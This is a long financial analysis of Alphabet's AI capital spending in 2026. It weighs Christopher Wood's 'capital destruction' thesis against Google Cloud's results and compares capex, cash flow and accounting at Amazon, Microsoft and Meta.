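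Some famous investors were more pessimistic, but about the whole market rather than Alphabet's spending in particular. The hedge-fund manager Paul Tudor Jones said on 13 October that he would bet against US stocks throughout 2027 because conditions resembled those just before the dot-com crash. Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, had warned that investors were probably in a bubble.

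### The share price in November

The shares recovered a little in the weeks after the results, then fell again. Early on 20 November they were trading at about $272, down 6% in 24 hours from roughly $290, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 6.08% to $272.17* (2026). This time the fall was part of a broad drop in AI stocks, which ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) links to worries that their boom might be over. The selling had eased by 25 November, when US stocks made up most of their steep early losses, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

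At $272, the shares were 32% below their May record and slightly below their March low of $273.50. Investors who bought new shares from Alphabet in June, at $352 or more, had lost at least 23%.

A lower share price also means the next share sale would dilute existing owners more. Alphabet had to issue about 28 million shares to raise $10 billion at $352 a share, and would need to issue almost 37 million to raise the same amount at $272.

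## Will the spending earn a return?

The best-known case against the spending comes from Christopher Wood, the Jefferies strategist who thought in November that the race might peak this year. Wood argues that the AI boom will most likely end in "massive capital destruction" in the United States. When Shontell raised Wood's October report on stage, Porat replied that a company struggling to keep up with demand should be able to earn a return. Google Cloud's results so far support her view, but they can't show what computing will sell for in 2030, when servers bought in 2027 will still need to generate a return.

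### Wood's argument

Wood has made versions of the same case since June in his newsletter, *GREED & fear*. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. Chinese companies now offer AI models almost as good as the best American ones, at a fraction of the price. Many are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.
2. Customers will therefore treat models as a commodity and buy whichever is cheapest, so prices will keep falling.
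3. American AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic will then earn too little to pay for all the computing they have ordered.
4. The hyperscalers have built data centers on the strength of those orders, increasingly with borrowed money.
5. Investors will eventually refuse to fund more, and much of what the US companies have spent will be lost.

His emphasis has shifted. In June the biggest risk he saw to the technology rally was a "sudden realisation by investors" that the hyperscalers and the laboratories would not earn a return, according to ANI's *Jefferies* (2026). He also saw "zero sign" of capex slowing. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* reports that by late July he was calling capital destruction his long-standing "base case". The October report focuses on the cloud companies' dependence on two loss-making customers, according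 to 龙, in *Jefferies警告“2008时刻*.

Wood expects the reckoning in the not-too-distant future but gives no date, so neither strong spending in 2027 nor a weak year for AI shares would settle whether he is right.

### How strong is his evidence?

Wood first made the claim about quality in June, when he wrote that he was "no expert" but had heard from better-informed people that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, nearly matched Anthropic's models for corporate customers at a quarter of the cost per token. By October his example was Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, with an estimated 95% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

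The missing 5% hardly matters for summarizing an email, but it matters much more when an AI agent has to get 20 steps right in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes 82% of such tasks, while one that succeeds 94% of the time finishes 29%. Customers with long tasks may keep paying extra for the better model, at least until the cheaper ones catch up.

Wood's usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models with one account:

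| Week ended | Top Chinese models | Top US models | Chinese share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 June | 21.4 trillion tokens | 5.8 trillion | 79% |
| 19 July | 36.4 trillion | 7.4 trillion | 83% |
| 27 September | 76.1 trillion | 14.2 trillion | 84% |

Use of the Chinese models grew very quickly from only 4.4 trillion tokens a week in late April. But customers were adding Chinese models faster than they were dropping American ones. Use of the American models also rose by 147% between June and September, and the Chinese share barely moved after July.

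OpenRouter is also a small and probably unrepresentative part of the market. ANI notes that the June figures cover only its nine most-used models. Developers who use a service built for switching between models are likely to care more about price than a bank that buys directly from Google. In April, Google's models were already processing over 16 billion tokens a minute for direct customers, or about 161 trillion a week. That is more than the combined Chinese and American totals on OpenRouter five months later. Shontell reports Moonshot's claim that 70% of its usage comes from outside China. This is some evidence that Moonshot is popular beyond its home market, but it doesn't show how much those users pay.

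Wood's best evidence is the fall in prices. An index from the data company Silicon Data put the average price of a million tokens at $0.98, a record low and 52% below its peak in May. Some of that fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no company cuts its prices. If American models' prices did fall by 52% while their use on OpenRouter rose by 147%, their revenue there would still have grown by about 18%. But the laboratories would have had to process nearly two and a half times as many tokens to earn that revenue.

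Google has less direct exposure to token prices than OpenAI or Anthropic. At $0.98 per million, those 161 trillion tokens a week would bring in about $8 billion a year, or a tenth of Google Cloud's revenue at its first-quarter pace, though this is very rough because Google's own prices differ from the average. Much of the cloud business is renting out computing and selling other services, and a company can run a Chinese open-weight model on servers it rents from Google. Cheap models would hurt Google more if customers moved them to their own machines, as one of Wood's unnamed contacts said companies were doing, or if the labs that rent its servers couldn't pay.

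Wood himself expects cheap tokens to increase demand for hardware. In June, when Jefferies was adding memory-chip makers to its portfolios, he cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending on it rises. If he is right, data centers could stay full while the profit goes to whoever sells the scarcest component.

### Porat's reply

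Porat called it "illogical" to say that Alphabet is short of capacity because demand is so strong "and yet you can't drive a return on it". Lake gives the full quotation, which *Fortune* shortened in its later summary.

She is right that a shortage benefits whoever owns the computing capacity. Alphabet can choose its customers, keep its machines busy and probably charge more for new contracts, so there is little reason to worry about empty data centers in 2026.

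Even if a company can sell everything it offers at today's price, its revenue over the life of the equipment may not cover the cost. Every competitor facing the same shortage is building too, and their new capacity will arrive at about the same time. Some of the current demand comes from laboratories spending investors' money, and some from Alphabet's own teams, which don't pay a market price.

Porat seems to accept some of this, in particular that a shortage does not guarantee a return. She told Shontell that an attractive return depends on adding enough value for customers to increase revenue, and on "how efficiently do we deliver that compute capacity".

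### A full data center that loses money

Suppose a company buys 10,000 servers at $60,000 each, for $600 million in all. They can run for six years. In the first year customers pay $350 million to use them, and electricity, staff and repairs cost $100 million a year. Customers rent every server for as long as the company runs it, but the price they pay falls by a fixed percentage each year:

revenue in year *n* = $350 million × (1 − yearly price fall)^(*n* − 1)

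The company switches the servers off once a year's revenue would no longer cover the running costs.

| Yearly price fall | Years worth running | Total revenue | Running costs | Profit after buying the servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | $2,100 million | $600 million | $900 million |
| 10% | 6 | $1,640 million | $600 million | $440 million |
| 20% | 6 | $1,291 million | $600 million | $91 million |
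| 30% | 4 | $887 million | $400 million | −$113 million |
| 40% | 3 | $686 million | $300 million | −$214 million |

The company breaks even when prices fall by a little over 23% a year. If they fall by 20% a year, the $91 million profit is a return of about 6.5% a year before tax and the cost of the building, only slightly more than the 5.75% Alphabet pays on the longest of its February dollar bonds. Porat could truthfully say the company is capacity constrained in every row of the table.

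With a price fall of 30%, the servers still work in the fifth year but aren't worth the electricity.

The return depends on what a server earns per hour, which can stay steady even if token prices fall sharply. If the price of a token halves but better software lets the same server produce twice as many, its revenue doesn't change. Google has lowered the cost of AI answers in Search, which shows that such savings are possible, but some of them came from new hardware, which didn't raise the output of older servers.

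New hardware can make the problem worse. The TPU 8i reportedly delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the chip before it. To offer the same value, the older chip's price would have to fall by about 44% (1 − 1/1.8), nearly twice the yearly fall at which the example breaks even. During a shortage customers have less choice, and many have signed contracts for years ahead. Once supply meets demand, owners of old chips will have to compete with new ones. Alphabet's returns therefore depend heavily on how long the shortage lasts.

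### What Google Cloud earns

The current numbers look nothing like capital destruction. Google Cloud's growth has sped up all year, and its profit has risen faster than its revenue:

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Operating profit | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | $20.0 billion | 63% | $6.6 billion | 33% |
| Second quarter | $24.8 billion | 82% | $8.8 billion | 35% |
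| Third quarter | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | 36% |

A company can increase sales by selling below cost, so the margin is more persuasive than the growth rate. The margin widened despite higher depreciation and the Wiz acquisition. Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* shows that management had also warned in July that TPU sales would reduce the margin and that renting computing from outsiders was expensive in the short run. TPU system sales contributed to the third quarter's growth, but Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that growth without them was also "very, very strong", though he gave no figure (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

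Alphabet's executives often mention return on invested capital but don't publish it, and the growth they point to instead is a different thing. A crude estimate is possible. Google Cloud's operating profit was $3.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua, so it has since risen by $7.5 billion a quarter. After tax at 21%, that is about $24 billion a year. Alphabet's capex over the last four quarters was $160 billion:

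$24 billion ÷ $160 billion = 15%

The figure probably understates the cloud business's return on its own investment, because the $160 billion also pays for Search and Google DeepMind, and many of the new data centers aren't running yet. But it may overstate the return because depreciation hasn't caught up with the spending, and some of the profit comes from selling TPUs, which don't count as capex. The figure is decent evidence that the capacity running now makes good money, but not that a data center opening in 2028 will.

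Google Cloud's profit also leaves out some of the cost of building the models it sells, because Alphabet records some shared AI research outside its business divisions. In the first quarter, the divisions' combined operating profit was $5.4 billion more than Alphabet's own, according to figures from its April call. That gap also includes head-office and legal costs, and Search uses the same models, so Google Cloud should not be charged for all of it. Charging it for half would have reduced its first-quarter profit by two-fifths.

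The backlog gives some idea of future revenue. It stood at $567.7 billion for all of Alphabet at the end of September, according to Rijo. That is 23% more than Google Cloud's backlog in March. If Alphabet recognizes just over half of it as revenue within two years, the share Ashkenazi expected in April, existing contracts will bring in about $142 billion a year, somewhat more than Google Cloud's current annual pace of $123 billion.

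This protects Alphabet if prices fall early in a server's life, but less well if they fall later. It includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a venture that Alphabet partly owns and whose leases it has agreed to guarantee. All of it depends on customers being able to pay.

### Two customers and half the orders

At the end of June, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle had a combined backlog of $2.34 trillion, up 186% in a year. Wood says that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of it and that neither makes a profit. Jefferies' technology analysts estimate that the two companies provided about 45% of second-quarter revenue at Google Cloud Platform, the part of Google Cloud that rents out computing, and about 25% at Azure, Microsoft's equivalent.

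Alphabet doesn't publish the platform's revenue, but if it was four-fifths of Google Cloud's $24.8 billion, the estimate implies that the laboratories paid Google about $8.9 billion in the quarter, almost exactly Google Cloud's operating profit. If they had stopped paying, Google would have saved some electricity but still borne the cost of the servers, so most of the division's profit would have disappeared until Google found other customers for them.

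It also comes to about $36 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, according to figures Wood cites, and the company also rents computing from Google's competitors. The laboratories can keep paying if their revenue grows quickly or investors keep funding them. Wood predicted in June that Anthropic's growth would slow, and in October Shontell wrote that new figures suggested it may have flattened.

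Wood compares these contracts to the lending that led to the 2008 housing crisis, and describes them as unsecured loans to tenants who are losing money. The comparison is only partly fair, because a mortgage lender has already handed over the money, while Google has yet to supply most of the computing in the backlog. If a laboratory failed, Google would lose future revenue but keep the servers, and while computing is short it could rent them to someone else or use them itself. But a large laboratory is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak everywhere, and Google would then have far more trouble finding a replacement customer.

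Google Cloud has many other customers. Kurian said in October that more than 100 were significant users of TPUs, and that nearly 90% of the 100 largest US companies use Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses. About 75 customers had used at least 10 trillion tokens in the past year, up from 35 in April. Pichai said in April that customers were spending 45% more than they had originally committed to. These figures are good evidence of broad interest, but they don't show how much of the revenue comes from the few largest customers.

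### Anthropic as customer and investment

Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic. Google's stake was 14% in early 2025, according to court filings. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

Investing in a customer complicates Alphabet's accounts. Suppose Alphabet invests $1 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends all of it on Google Cloud. Google Cloud reports $1 billion of extra revenue and, at its third-quarter margin, about $360 million of extra profit. Alphabet's free cash flow also rises, because Anthropic's payment counts as operating cash flow, while the investment counts as neither an operating cost nor capex. Yet Alphabet has less cash than before, because it paid to run the servers, and it now owns a $1 billion stake in a company that may or may not succeed.

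There is nothing improper about Alphabet investing in Anthropic, a cloud customer that uses the computing it buys and gets most of its money from its own customers and other investors. But a sale that Alphabet helps to finance is weaker evidence of a return than a sale to a bank or a retailer. Google Cloud's growth therefore becomes weaker evidence as more of Alphabet's investment money goes to its cloud customers.

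The stake can also raise Alphabet's reported profit. When new investors value Anthropic more highly, Alphabet records a gain without selling any of its stake. According to 龙, Wood calculates that the annual profits of the four largest hyperscalers rose by $222 billion in the year to June, while their non-operating income, mostly gains of this kind, rose by $224 billion. He concludes that the gains explain all of the profit growth.

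That goes too far. If his profit figure is after tax, he should compare it with the after-tax gains, which would be about $177 billion at a 21% rate. Much of Alphabet's share of the gains came from SpaceX rather than an AI laboratory. The gains also don't count toward operating income, and Alphabet's operating income kept growing in the third quarter while its shareholdings lost money.

Wood's argument about the risk is stronger. If Anthropic did badly, Alphabet could lose a large customer, the value of its stake and the income from servers it had built to fill Anthropic's orders, all at once.

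### The return in Search

Search brings in twice as much revenue as Google Cloud, and Alphabet has said even less about what AI earns in Search. In April, Nowak asked Pichai where in Search new computing would produce a return over the next twelve months. Pichai talked about rising usage and the opportunity for AI agents but gave no figure.

The third-quarter results don't supply one either. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter and below the 15% analysts expected, according to Gerut. Clicks on ads across Google's own sites and apps rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4%, Rijo reports from the quarterly filing. Clicks had risen 11% over the first nine months, so their growth was slowing while the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Google therefore seems to be getting fewer paid clicks per search on average,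 though it still has to pay for the computing behind every answer.

Some of the benefit shows up in Search ads. Schindler said in April that campaigns using Google's AI tools made up more than 30% of its customers' spending on Search ads, and that these advertisers were getting more sales for the same money. But many of them would have advertised on Google anyway, so not all of their spending counts as a return on AI.

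To judge the return, Alphabet would need to know how much Search would earn without the AI features, which it can't observe. A short experiment could compare users who see AI answers with users who don't, but it would miss users who might leave for ChatGPT over several years if Search had no AI answers. If the features keep competitors from taking 5% of Search revenue, they are worth about $12.7 billion a year at the third quarter's pace, but Alphabet would report no growth from them.

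## How does Alphabet's stance compare with Amazon's, Microsoft's and Meta's?

None of the other three hyperscalers has given a figure for 2027 either. Amazon expects a significant increase, which is almost exactly Alphabet's position. Microsoft says its spending will speed up in the first half of 2027, and Meta is still working on its budget.

| | 2025 capex | 2026 guidance | On 2027 | Third-quarter capex as share of revenue | Latest free cash flow |
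| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Significant increase | 40% | −$9.1 billion (quarter) |
| Amazon | $128 billion | About $220 billion | Significant increase | 38% | −$42.4 billion (12 months) |
| Microsoft | About $118 billion | About $170 billion | Faster spending from January to June | 49% | +$18.6 billion (quarter) |
| Meta | About $72 billion | $135–145 billion | Budget in preparation | 54% | −$2.1 billion (quarter) |

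The table uses calendar years. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its latest results are for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. The companies also define capex differently, which matters most for Microsoft.

### Amazon

Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than Alphabet. 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that Amazon kept its 2026 forecast at about $220 billion and expects a significant increase in 2027. The article is in Chinese, so Amazon's English wording may have differed slightly.

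Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave much the same reason as Alphabet. He said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (roughly 2.3 million a year) and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. He also gave forecasts that investors can check. He expects sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from today's annual pace of $184 billion would take growth of about 40% a year over five years, or 18% a year over ten.

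Amazon's $220 billion forecast for 2026 looks low. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), operating cash flow over the twelve months to September was $168.3 billion and free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion, so capex must have been $210.7 billion. About $38 billion of that fell in the last quarter of 2025, which leaves roughly $172 billion for the first nine months of 2026. To reach the forecast, Amazon would need to spend only $48 billion in the fourth quarter, more than a third less than in the third. If it matched the third quarter's $75.9 billion, the year's total would be about $248 billion. Jassy kept the forecast anyway, so perhaps some third-quarter payments came early.

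Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading. The headline of Herrera (2026), *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, attributes the fall to AI spending. But earnings of $1.89 a share also missed analysts' estimates (Bishop, 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*), and the company gave a cautious sales forecast for the holiday season (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon had announced in July that it was raising its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion.

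### Microsoft

Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, up 30% on the year before. Analysts had expected $50.7 billion, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said capex fell short because other companies were late delivering some of the computing capacity Microsoft had arranged to use. She expected more than $50 billion in the following quarter and about $170 billion for calendar 2026.

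Hood expects capex to "accelerate" in the first half of 2027, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). She attributed this to more processors, higher memory and storage prices, and the late capacity. Some of the increase is therefore spending delayed from 2026, and some will cover higher prices rather than add computing capacity. She gave no forecast for the second half of 2027, which falls in Microsoft's next financial year.

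Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to stay positive in the financial year ending in June 2027. Alphabet hasn't made a similar forecast. Microsoft might still borrow, since Hood said it would use other sources of funding when they looked attractive.

Microsoft's mix of spending has changed too. About three-quarters of the quarter's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from about half in the same quarter a year earlier. Alphabet puts about 60% into servers. The categories don't match exactly, but Microsoft seems to be putting a larger share than Alphabet into equipment that can earn revenue soon. Microsoft can also cut back on processors more quickly than on half-finished buildings, although processors lose their value sooner.

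Microsoft's shares rose in after-hours trading, as revenue and earnings beat estimates and Azure, its cloud-computing business, grew 48% to $33.2 billion. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports a gain of about 2.5%, while *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports about 4%. The shares were trading lower during the next day's session, when Alphabet's plunge dragged on the market.

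### Meta

Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that the company raised the bottom of its 2026 forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the top at $145 billion. In July it had also raised only the bottom, from $125 billion to $130 billion.

Meta has avoided committing to a level of capital spending for 2027 all year. On 29 April, the evening Alphabet first promised a significant increase, an analyst asked Meta about its plans. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and chief financial officer Susan Li gave no definite answer but hinted at higher spending (Bleeker, 2026). In July Meta again gave no 2027 guidance, though it was racing to build capacity over the next two years, according to Dolphin Research's *META (Minutes)* (2026). By October it was still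 developing its budget and planned to keep investing substantially in AI and its established business, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

Legal bills give Meta an unusual reason to keep its spending plans flexible. On the day of its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal, but if it loses, the penalties will equal about nine weeks of capex at the third quarter's rate. Meta will also pay US states about $18 billion over ten years to settle claims about harm to teenagers, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate.

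Meta's shares rose more than 5% after hours. Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) reported the same rise the next morning, before the New York market opened. A week later Herrera wrote that Meta's capital spending and negative cash flow had sent the shares down. Both accounts could be right, because the Nasdaq's 2.6% fall on 22 October may have erased the after-hours gain.

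The four companies' shares initially moved more in line with revenue results than with capex plans. Meta and Microsoft beat revenue estimates and their shares rose, even though Meta raised its spending forecast. Amazon and Alphabet missed estimates and their shares fell, even though Alphabet left its forecast unchanged. Four cases can't prove much, and Microsoft's low capex may have helped its shares, but the pattern fits the view that weak advertising hurt Alphabet's shares more in October than the 2027 spending plan did.

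### What each company counts

The biggest accounting difference concerns finance leases. Suppose each company leases a $10 billion data center this way and repays the $10 billion evenly over ten years. Leaving out interest, they would report the following capex:

| | First year | Ten years in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Meta | $1 billion | $10 billion |
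| Alphabet | None | None |
| Amazon | None | None |

Microsoft's headline capital spending figure includes the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins, while Meta's includes the repayments as Meta makes them. Alphabet and Amazon count only what they pay to buy property and equipment, so their headline figures leave out finance leases.

In the latest quarter, finance leases made up $7.4 billion of Microsoft's $45.2 billion in capital spending. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, which is the closest match to Alphabet's measure. The gap between the two totals isn't exactly $7.4 billion because Microsoft pays for some equipment in a different quarter from the one in which it arrives. Measured in cash, Microsoft's capital spending was 43% of revenue rather than 49%, closer to Alphabet's 40%. If the same proportion held all year, Microsoft's $170 billion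 for 2026 would be about $148 billion.

Amazon reports its capital spending after subtracting the money it receives from property sales and incentives, so its figure is slightly smaller than a gross figure. The figure also includes spending on warehouses, delivery, robots and satellites, so it overstates what Amazon spends on computing. Most of the total goes to AWS, but Amazon didn't give a precise split.

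Comparing capex with revenue also flatters Amazon. Amazon (2026) reported sales of $201.9 billion for the quarter, mostly from retail, which leaves little profit per dollar to invest. Operating cash flow is a better measure of what a company can afford:

| | Period to September 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capex paid | Capex as share of cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 12 months | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 125% |
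| Alphabet | 12 months | About $180 billion | $160 billion | 89% |
| Alphabet | Quarter | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | 121% |
| Meta | Quarter | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | 106% |
| Microsoft | Quarter | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | 68% |

Over a full year, Alphabet still generated about $20 billion more cash than it spent on capex, while Amazon fell $42 billion short. In its latest quarter, however, Alphabet's cash flow relative to capex was much closer to Amazon's for the year. Microsoft is the only one of the four that could raise its capex by nearly half and still pay for it from current cash flow.

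### Is the total really over $720 billion?

Shontell put the four companies' combined 2026 capex at more than $720 billion, using analysts' estimates that Bloomberg had compiled in July. Current guidance adds up to almost the same amount:

$195–205 billion + $220 billion + $170 billion + $135–145 billion = $720–740 billion

The estimate is therefore still within the range, though now at the bottom of it. The four spent about $409 billion in 2025, so the range's midpoint, $730 billion, is a 78% rise. Alphabet accounts for about a third of the increase, more than any of the other three.

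The combined total could be noticeably different if all the companies were measured on the same basis. Putting Microsoft on a cash basis would lower it by about $22 billion, to roughly $700–720 billion. If Amazon repeated its third-quarter spending in the fourth, the total would rise by about $28 billion. Quoting the combined figure to the nearest $10 billion is therefore too precise.

Gerut cites higher figures from Melissa Otto of S&P Global, $790 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027. Otto was describing technology infrastructure spending generally, and Gerut doesn't list the companies, so the figures probably cover more than these four.

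### Selling computing or using it

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all have backlogs of signed orders. AWS has $578 billion and Alphabet has $568 billion. Microsoft's results release, *FY27 Q1*, reports $677 billion, but this includes Office subscriptions and other software as well as computing. Hood expects Microsoft to recognize about 30% of the total as revenue within a year.

Meta has no comparable order book because it uses most of its computing itself. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion third-quarter revenue (Meta, 2026), so its spending on AI has to pay off by increasing the number of ads people see or the value of each one. In that quarter, Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each. Better AI probably helped, but Meta can't tell investors how much of the growth would have happened without it.

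Meta also expects AI to save money. Li said that its Muse models could analyze posts and ads at over 80% lower cost per item than its earlier systems. The figure came from offline tests, and Meta did not say whether the models had saved money in live operation.

Alphabet falls between Amazon and Microsoft on one side and Meta on the other. Its cloud customers pay for some of the new capacity under contract, while Search, YouTube and Google DeepMind use the rest. If AI did less for advertising than expected, Alphabet could rent more of its servers to outsiders, which would be harder for Meta without an established cloud business. But while computing capacity is short, Alphabet's cloud business competes with its own services and research for the same machines.

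The crude return calculated earlier for Google Cloud, 15%, can be repeated for AWS. Its operating profit was $17.8 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year before:

($17.8 billion − $11.4 billion) × 4 quarters × 0.79 after tax ÷ $210.7 billion of capex ≈ 10%

Amazon's capex includes warehouses and satellites, and Alphabet's includes spending on Search, so neither percentage measures the return on data centers alone. Google Cloud's profit also includes chip sales. The comparison is too rough to show that Alphabet invests better than Amazon, but it gives no sign that Alphabet is getting less for its money.

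### Whose chips?

All four companies design some of their own AI chips. Alphabet doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin when it uses its own chips, called TPUs, so $200 billion of its capital spending may buy more computing than $200 billion spent by another company.

Google already sells its chips to outsiders, and Amazon plans to do the same. Jassy said that customers wanted Amazon's Trainium AI chip outside AWS and that the company intended to offer it there at the end of 2027. He also said that customers using Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, had saved more than $2 billion in the quarter. That is Amazon's own estimate, and it depends on which chips the customers would otherwise have used.

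Microsoft relies more on suppliers, though it has an AI chip called Maia and a general-purpose processor called Cobalt. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the coming Maia 300 would produce 40% more tokens per watt than leading GPU systems. For a company waiting for electricity, this could matter as much as a lower price, because the same power connection would serve more customers. Companies can also add capacity without capex. Nadella said Microsoft had raised its Copilot assistant's throughput by more than 50% in a quarter.

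### Other people's buildings and money

Microsoft rents GPUs from specialist companies, and when those companies deliver late, it has less computing capacity to sell. Hood said some of these contracts had slipped into the first half of 2027 and that Microsoft was making up part of the gap by using its existing machines more efficiently. Alphabet also rents some computing capacity but builds most of its data centers itself.

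Meta has brought in outside investors for a large data center in Louisiana. It formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl in 2025 and kept a 20% stake, according to VectorShift's summary of Meta's results call. The venture pays for construction and Meta rents the site, so Meta records much of the cost as rent over many years instead of as capex at the start. Meta's $135–145 billion therefore excludes some of the construction done for it.

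Such arrangements often depend on private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. Shontell reports that by some estimates these funds have lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, often to smaller cloud operators and to special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to own one project and borrow against it. If the funds became less willing to lend, Microsoft's suppliers and Meta's partners could be affected before Microsoft or Meta. Alphabet is also exposed because it has promised to cover leases for other companies.

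### Who needs OpenAI and Anthropic most?

On Microsoft's call, Goldman Sachs analyst Gabriela Borges said that OpenAI had provided 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter. That would be about $10 billion, or almost a third of Azure's revenue if all of it went through Azure. Jefferies estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together provided only about a quarter of Azure's revenue in the previous quarter, so either OpenAI's share has grown quickly or some of its payments are for things other than Azure.

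Nadella said that a few quarters of growth from "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" did not amount to a business, and that he would rather wait for a broad range of companies than sell to large buyers at the wrong price. The cash Microsoft earns from Office makes it easier to take that position.

Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Herrera, who cites Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. That averages about $6.8 billion a year, or 5% of Azure's current annual revenue rate. The revenue is useful to Azure, but Azure could withstand losing it.

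Amazon's relationship with Anthropic affects its profits as well as its cloud sales. A year earlier, gains on its Anthropic investments had added $9.5 billion to Amazon's quarterly profit before tax. Without a similar gain this time, net income fell slightly, even though operating income reached $28.1 billion and the operating margin was the highest in the company's history. Alphabet also has a stake in Anthropic, so its profits can rise and fall in the same way.

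By Jefferies' estimates, Google's cloud business depends more on the two laboratories than Microsoft's does. They matter less to Alphabet as a whole, because the payments those estimates imply were less than a tenth of its revenue. Meta sells them little or nothing, so a failure at either laboratory would hurt it mainly by making lenders and investors more cautious about AI.

### Is Alphabet more aggressive?

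Alphabet's wording on 2027 is ordinary. Amazon's is nearly identical, and Microsoft's points the same way for the half-year it covers. Only Meta has declined to say that capex will rise, and its current pace suggests that it will:

| | Likely fourth-quarter capex | Four quarters at that pace | Compared with 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $68 billion | $272 billion | +36% |
| Microsoft | Over $50 billion | Over $200 billion | +18% or more |
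| Meta | At least $38–48 billion | At least $152–192 billion | +13% to +33% or more |

The Meta row assumes that the company spent no more in the first quarter than the $31 billion it spent in the second. Amazon isn't in the table because its guidance implies an implausible drop in fourth-quarter spending. At its third-quarter pace, Amazon would spend $304 billion in 2027, 38% more than its forecast for 2026.

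Alphabet's capex should more than double in 2026, compared with rises of about 94% at Meta, 72% at Amazon and 44% at Microsoft. Another significant increase would place greater demands on Alphabet's finances than one would have a year ago. But the gap in growth rates may narrow in 2027. If Alphabet spends $300 billion that year, its capex will rise by 50%. The consensus of $1.04 trillion for all four companies would then leave $740 billion for the other three, a rise of about 40%. That would make Alphabet somewhat more aggressive than its peers, but hardly an outlier.

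Alphabet is also vaguer than Amazon and Microsoft about what investors should expect alongside the spending. Jassy has forecast how fast AWS will grow in 2027 and 2028, and Hood has said that Microsoft's free cash flow will stay positive until at least the middle of 2027. Investors can hold both companies to those forecasts. Alphabet has said it will spend significantly more, but has given no comparable target for cloud revenue or limit on how negative its free cash flow could become.
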